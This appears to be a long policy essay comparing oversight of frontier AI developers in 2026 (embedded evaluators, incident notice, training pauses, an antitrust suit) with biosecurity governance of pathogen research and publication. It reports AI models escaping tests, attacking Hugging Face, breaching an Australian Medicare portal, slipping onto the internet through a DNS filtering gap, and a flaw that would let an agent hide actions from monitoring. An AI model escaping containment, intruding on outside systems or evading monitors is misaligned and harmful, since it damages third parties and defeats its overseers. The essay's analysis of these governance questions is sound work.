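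OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may examine the decisions at each stage. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions. American funding agencies can likewise overrule the central board on dangerous pathogen research, but that board, unlike the Safety Advisory Group, is supposed to be independent of the people who can overrule it.

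Even with the gates in place, people still need to react quickly during research. On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and somebody began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours before people at the company decided to stop it.

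OpenAI has also set out how it decides whether to tell the public about an incident. Any employee can propose publishing a case, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This lets employees raise problems that managers might prefer to keep quiet, but the company still makes the final decision unless a law requires a report.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Before these arrangements, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release, on terms that the developer set. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting article. METR disclosed this at the top of the article, but readers could not tell what OpenAI had asked it to change.

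Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), like METR, objects to testing only finished models. Apollo, a British organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI, cites the July attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI models still in testing. It adds that much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Another problem is that some models recognize when they are being tested.

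In September 2026, after details of that attack became public, leaders of several AI companies promised to admit *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if the assessors had too little access or staff, or if companies ignored their findings.

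#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. The company compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot end the visit. METR is a nonprofit that is there at Anthropic's invitation, and it cannot stop a project. Still, its staff can follow the work from day to day, which neither the California Office of Emergency Services nor the EU's AI Office does.

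#### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Organization | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
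| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests missed | Samples of the model, its training records and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with access to a few models and selected tests |
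| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published unusually full terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. If it refuses a request for more access, Transluce will publish what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can also complain directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

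OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, but the board committee will receive the complete version. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. If it finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, OpenAI's directors will know but the public will not, even though this is the stage when outsiders have the least information.

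Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly what its staff could and could not examine. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

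#### How far this falls short of the promise

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with employees help assessors find what they have overlooked.

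Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee could not use this route to raise a concern quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

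Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI. That seems right, because an outside specialist can make a model safer without giving the public an independent check on it, and only the other three groups were chosen mainly to provide such a check.

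The arrangement at OpenAI is too new to judge by its results. As of early December, none of the four groups had published findings from it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two substantial reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The first, dated October 20, was *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low in July. METR agreed on balance with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

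METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. This matters more for the future than for July, because reassurance that depends on models' limited abilities stops being valid as they improve, and someone would have to notice when that happened.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, readers of the public version would not have known that it gave too favorable an impression.

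The second review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

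On November 10 the company announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. According to NPR, the assessment alarmed people in the field because it suggested that companies might be close to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some called for new regulation.

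Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up too. That is plausible, since every competitor would want to know how a company doubled its pace, and publishing the details could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But outsiders cannot check the estimate without that evidence. They have to rely on METR's judgment and on its account of what Anthropic removed, much as federal auditors had to trust the expertise of the HHS review group while its membership was secret.

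METR published both reviews even though they contradicted the company in important respects. That is better evidence of METR's independence than any written agreement, though it comes from only one evaluator and one company.

### Warnings, notice and dismissals

In other recorded cases at OpenAI in 2026, people had relevant information that either did not reach the right person or did not change the decision.

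#### The warnings before July

According to The Straits Times, the two OpenAI employees whose emails about security went unheeded wrote that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests of their abilities. They sent those emails before the July attack, which OpenAI later described as a warning shot for itself and the world.

The warnings went to people responsible for meeting the release date. SB 53, already in force in 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and to brief their officers and directors on the reports at least every three months. Such a channel could have brought the complaint to the board without going through the executives. The published account does not show whether the two employees tried one, and the law does not require directors to act on the reports.

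After the attack, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own investigations.

#### Australia's late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

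None of the American rules would clearly have produced an earlier warning. According to the published facts, the breach had minor effects and caused no injuries, so it probably does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. If it did, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California, but not the foreign government whose system the model had entered. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

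A rule based on the Select Agent Program would instead require developers to notify the government and the system's owner immediately of any unauthorized entry into an outside system, however small the damage. Developers would object that they could not always tell at once whether a model had done anything wrong. Laboratories have the same difficulty, and they report first and sort out the minor cases later, as they did with the 42 releases in 2024 that turned out to carry little or no risk.

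#### Three dismissals

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October because an investigation had uncovered a "breach of trust" over sensitive information.

Korbak and colleagues give a different explanation for each case. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

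Balesni was working on a commitment among several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, this work was discussed with executives and board members, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents outside.

Wang's case concerned an email inbox that an executive had given Wang access to for recruiting. Wang asked the technical staff to remove that access, but they failed to do so. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported this to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about less easily monitored models to the press.

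OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to punish careless handling of them, and a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The researchers complained partly that nobody could tell what the rules were, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

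The law gives employees in this position limited help. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to address it. It does not protect staff who report to an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

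## Pauses on pathogen research and on AI training

Inspectors and embedded assessors usually deal with problems at a single laboratory or company. Sometimes people come to doubt a whole line of research, and scientists, officials or executives pause all of it while they work out how to continue safely.

Unlike a ban, a pause should end, so the condition for restarting work is important. It also matters who calls the pause, what it covers, who is exempt and who checks that the work has stopped. A pause that covers too little lets dangerous experiments carry on, while one that covers too much also stops work on vaccines and treatments unless somebody can grant exemptions.

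### Four pauses in the life sciences

| Pause | Who called it | What had to stop | What could continue | What would end it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Eleven American scientists | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Other genetic research | An assessment of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Nobody |
| H5N1 bird flu, January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments to make the virus spread more easily among mammals | Research on strains found in nature | Time for public discussion, at first 60 days | Nobody |
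| US funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | The White House | New federal funding for certain work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Routine tests of natural strains, and exempted projects | A federal policy for reviewing such work | Agencies, for their own grants |
| Executive Order 14292, from May 2025 | President Trump | Federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Research outside the order's definition | A new federal policy and agency guidance | Grant holders first, then agencies |

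In 1974 the eleven scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They could not enforce the request, but few laboratories could do such work yet, and anyone who ignored it would have had to present the results to the colleagues who had made it. The request had less influence in the Soviet Union, which had just started Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program. Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause.

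The H5N1 researchers, who included the leaders of both ferret studies, planned to stop for 60 days while governments and the public discussed the work. The discussion took longer, and they extended the pause to a year. Even then, they agreed to resume only in countries that had settled their safety conditions, so scientists with American funding had to wait for the US government to decide.

The White House called its own pause 21 months later, after several accidents at government laboratories. It withheld new money from experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. It could only ask scientists who already had public or private money to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it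 thought the pause covered.

The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let about half of the affected projects continue. Several of these were on MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. Mice do not normally catch MERS, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to infect mice and test treatments on them. The pause covered this work because its wording referred to mammals in general.

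During the 2014 pause, NIH kept funding EcoHealth's spike-protein experiments on the bat virus WIV1 at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The modified virus could infect human cells, and some critics argue that the pause should have covered the work. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service says NIH reportedly also concluded that the study did not meet the criteria.

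President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy on dual-use research was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies had to suspend funding for such research in the United States, at least until officials had replaced the 2024 policy.

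Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work. It also told scientists with existing grants to look for dangerous gain-of-function research in their projects and work out how to halt it safely, although detailed guidance did not exist yet. As of May 9, no other agency had told its grant holders what to do.

Officials had 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy, but they published it more than ten months late. The roughly 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, were still on hold when it was published. They probably still are, since the guidance needed to lift the suspension had not appeared publicly by early December 2026.

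### Two readings of the record

Supporters of pauses can point to the rules that followed. The 1974 pause led to Asilomar, the NIH guidelines and the biosafety committees that American universities still use. The US government published its first DURC policy two months into the H5N1 pause, and the 2014 pause ended with the P3CO framework. The 1974 pause also delayed only a narrow set of experiments, by about seven months.

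It is harder to show that the rules needed a pause. The White House wrote the 2024 policy without first stopping any research. The 2025 suspension then delayed the rules by setting that policy aside just as universities were ready to apply it, and for more than a year they had neither the policy nor a replacement.

Critics argue that pauses stop useful work and miss dangerous work. The exemptions from the 2014 pause support the first claim, because they show that NIH thought the pause had caught projects worth continuing. The two bird flu projects that later passed P3CO review were not exempted and did not regain their funding until 2019. The tuberculosis projects are a more recent example of a pause stopping useful work.

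The evidence that pauses miss dangerous work is less clear. Soviet scientists ignored the 1974 pause, and neither federal suspension could stop privately funded research. But the WIV1 study, the most famous alleged example of work that a pause missed, counts only if the experiment made the virus more dangerous, which the two sides dispute.

Nobody knows whether any of the four pauses prevented an accident. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single body collects reports of laboratory incidents in the United States and that reporting requirements vary by institution. Researchers therefore cannot compare the number of accidents during a pause with the number before or after it.

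The 1974 pause seems to have worked best. It covered two well-defined kinds of experiment, and those who proposed it had asked for an international meeting to decide what came next. The later pauses either overran their deadlines or depended on officials finishing a policy, which took three years in one case. Four pauses are too few to prove that a narrow scope and a scheduled decision made the difference, but both would make a pause less likely to last longer than intended.

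### The six-month letter of 2023

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute proposed that laboratories use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

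No leading developer paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that year. The letter was weak as a plan because a developer cannot measure how powerful a model is before training it, and no institution existed to inspect the companies' computers. In 1974 and 2012, the people calling for a pause included scientists who did the experiments and could keep their promise by stopping. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter had no frontier training run to stop, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

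By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for something similar. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, a more modest request than an immediate halt.

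### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI paused some of its own training soon afterward, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune (2026). In July, its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development of any model that reached this level.

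OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of the company's research computers, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of its models' activity. Smaller training runs continued, some of them to test the new safeguards.

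OpenAI reviewed other research jobs individually and let each one resume once it met the new security standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which was sensible because it minimized delays to the work most likely to end the pause. The virologists who needed MERS-infected mice, by contrast, had to apply for an exemption.

The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but quantified only the extra computing power used for monitoring, which it estimated at about 20 percent of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Monitoring continues after training resumes, so this extra computing is due more to the new safeguards than to the two lost weeks.

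OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but did not define how much would be enough. It told the White House that it would delay Astra, but nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document that had committed it to pausing.

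### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause came about because a model in training reached a public chatbot on September 20. The model was practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet, and it got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

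The company stopped that run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Customers could still use ChatGPT, and OpenAI decided never to restart the affected run, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on October 1.

*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the incident. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

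OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their isolated environments, reach forbidden services and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other organizations' computers. Brotli's developers released a corrected version after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

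These conditions were much clearer than those in August, but OpenAI both set them and judged whether it had met them. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, three weeks after the restart. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a separate review earlier in the year, including one that an AI agent could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified this.

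The company acknowledges that future models may find flaws that its tests missed. It now requires continuous security testing as part of authorizing new training, and it expects to pause again.

### Stopping one company or all of them

OpenAI can pause faster than a funder or a scientific field. It owns the computers, knows which jobs are running and can stop them without persuading anyone outside the company. NIAID had to work out which of its grants the 2014 pause covered and write to the institutions, and the H5N1 pause needed the agreement of researchers in several countries.

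A company can also abandon its promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

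Anthropic nevertheless paused some training that summer. The pause was hard for outsiders to follow, whereas in January 2012 virologists knew who had stopped and what they had agreed to stop doing. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after its models acted without authorization during security tests in July. The pause was probably in effect when Anthropic made its mid-August statement.

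Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals has some merit. When the leaders of the two ferret studies stopped together, neither could use the other's pause to get ahead. Federal funding pauses also affected competing American laboratories alike, although foreign and private ones could continue. But if OpenAI stopped for six months, its customers could switch to another company's better model. Its pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether it would risk losing customers that way.

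Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing across all leading developers instead of separate decisions by each company. Helen Toner, who was more positive about OpenAI's August pause, argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a company has enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. The two views are compatible, but only an outside check could show that a company had taken enough time.

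Frontier AI has few leading developers, so a pause by the whole field would need agreement from only a few companies. But those companies sell competing products, and an agreement to slow down could be illegal.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

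According to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination took place on September 12. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together and spend more effort on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

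American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets a company slow down on its own. The plaintiffs accept this and do not object when companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their case depends on whether the executives made an agreement or merely expressed the same opinion. Public endorsements of an essay are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because an executive can support a general slowdown without promising to delay anything.

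If the companies made an agreement, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that they were agreeing on safety standards rather than limiting competition. That argument would be easier to make for a shared test of safeguards than for a shared limit on how fast models improve, and OpenAI's November 2026 proposal contains both.

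Amodei's essay had asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would let companies compare hazards and safeguards, but it might not cover an agreement to stop training. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements and said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

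The companies may not get much help from Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without an exemption or a federal requirement to pause, a company can safely pause its own work but takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to pause.

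## Deciding what to publish

Unlike pausing an experiment, publishing a paper cannot be undone, because readers save copies within hours and retracting the paper does not remove them. By the time an editor rejects a paper about a dangerous virus, the work is finished, so the rejection does nothing about the virus itself.

Laboratory safety rules are little help in deciding what to publish, because they don't cover who may read about the work. In the best-known dispute over publication, nobody had accused the scientists of breaking a laboratory rule.

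### Two bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work with less virulent strains. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

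US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) that the board had no legal power over what the journals printed. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), NIH called the recommendations non-binding and promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to get the omitted details. Holtcamp reports in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the journals and researchers agreed, but *Science* wanted a written plan for supplying the details to responsible scientists who asked.

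The government never produced a workable plan. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was international, so no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers. Export law was another obstacle. DiEuliis and Gronvall explain in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) that US export controls can apply to research that scientists do not publish openly. American researchers might have needed a license even to discuss the missing details with foreign colleagues, including those watching for new flu strains.

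At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, during the flu researchers' voluntary pause, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the votes of March 29 and 30. The board voted unanimously that *Nature* should publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

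The majority thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that nobody could therefore misuse them in the near term. Knowing which mutations to look for might help health officials spot dangerous strains in nature and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to be hiding useful findings.

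The six dissenters, by contrast, thought Fouchier's data showed that his virus could spread through the air and was apparently as harmful as the strain he had started with. They also doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They thought focusing on laboratory-made mutations might even distract from the ones that mattered in nature.

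New evidence only partly explained the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. By March, the board was in effect choosing between publishing everything and keeping the details from health officials who might need them.

The US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

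### An export license for a manuscript

The Dutch government had to make its own decision about Fouchier's paper. According to a timeline from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the American debate took Dutch officials by surprise, and export control was the only legal instrument they could find. It could apply because EU rules require a license to send certain sensitive technology outside the union, and *Science* is an American journal.

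Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export license. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April 2012.

The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, pointed out that Fouchier had elsewhere described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Van der Bruggen said this in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

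Erasmus went to court over whether the government could demand a license for a manuscript. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in mid-2015. The appeals judges found that Erasmus had nothing to dispute because it had received the license it asked for. They did not decide whether the government could demand the license or whether the work was basic research. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed that scientists would still have to ask for a license.

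Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could enforce its decision. But export law was a poor fit for a scientific paper. Fouchier had announced his main result in Malta months before anyone mentioned a license. Van der Bruggen also thought an article in a Dutch journal might not formally need a license, even though people around the world could read it within minutes.

### The botulinum sequence

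Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and reported that available antitoxins did not neutralize it. Arnon himself decided to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, and the team's papers came out without it in October 2013. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had waived its usual requirement that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

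NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that keeping the sequence secret was Arnon's idea. Early reports said that the federal government had wanted this, but Korch, a health department official, wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014) that the government had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything. One of the journal's reviewers had opposed Arnon's idea and suggested waiting a year or two, then publishing everything once a countermeasure existed.

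Arnon was also slow to share the bacteria that made the toxin. The CDC first asked for them in 2011 and received them in January 2014. Without the bacteria or the sequence, other laboratories could not check whether the toxin was new. Andreas Rummel, a German researcher, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped hospitals recognize patients poisoned by the toxin.

Once the CDC had the bacteria, its scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found that an existing antitoxin worked. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, the Food and Drug Administration had already released the sequence in December 2014, because its scientists knew of the CDC's early results. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the Californians had tested an older, weaker antitoxin.

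Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised Arnon's team for recognizing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought the team should have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories. To prevent scientists from using security as an excuse to hold back their competitors, he suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that the authors could agree to release it by a set date.

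The delay in sharing the bacteria probably did more harm than the redaction. If the CDC had received them in 2011, it might have discovered before the papers came out that the antitoxin worked, and Arnon would have had much less reason to withhold the sequence.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans, Ryan Noyce and a colleague describing how they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out in nature. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before it was eradicated. Tonix, an American drug company, had modestly funded the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

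The horsepox work had passed several reviews. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that they got their university's approval, informed the World Health Organization and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. The publisher's committee on dual-use research unanimously favored publication, according to NEWS.am. DiEuliis and Gronvall note that the American policy on dual-use research of concern would not necessarily have covered the experiment even if it had been done in the United States, because horsepox was not on the policy's list of agents.

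MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* reports that others had urged journals to reject the horsepox paper. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argues that publishing the process made it technically easier to recreate smallpox. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) finds little scientific basis for the vaccine and an even weaker business case.

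Noyce and Evans reply that skilled scientists could already have worked out the method from earlier publications, and that others would still lack the training and equipment. DiEuliis and Gronvall mostly agree. They think the paper could help an experienced virologist but was not a recipe for smallpox, because the two viruses differ too much.

The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the decision to publish the paper or the earlier decision to do the experiment. The paper may have added little to what experts could already find, which supports the journal's decision. But news of the experiment had been public since July 2017, so anyone who wondered already knew that such a virus could be rebuilt. Only a reviewer who saw the proposal could have asked whether the hoped-for vaccine justified showing that it was possible.

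### How often journals intervene

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and colleagues sent a survey to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Holtcamp reports that of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 percent (about nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

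Many of these journals may never receive a paper on a dangerous pathogen, so the lack of a policy is not always negligence. But editors cannot report dual-use papers they do not recognize as such, and one respondent had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term.

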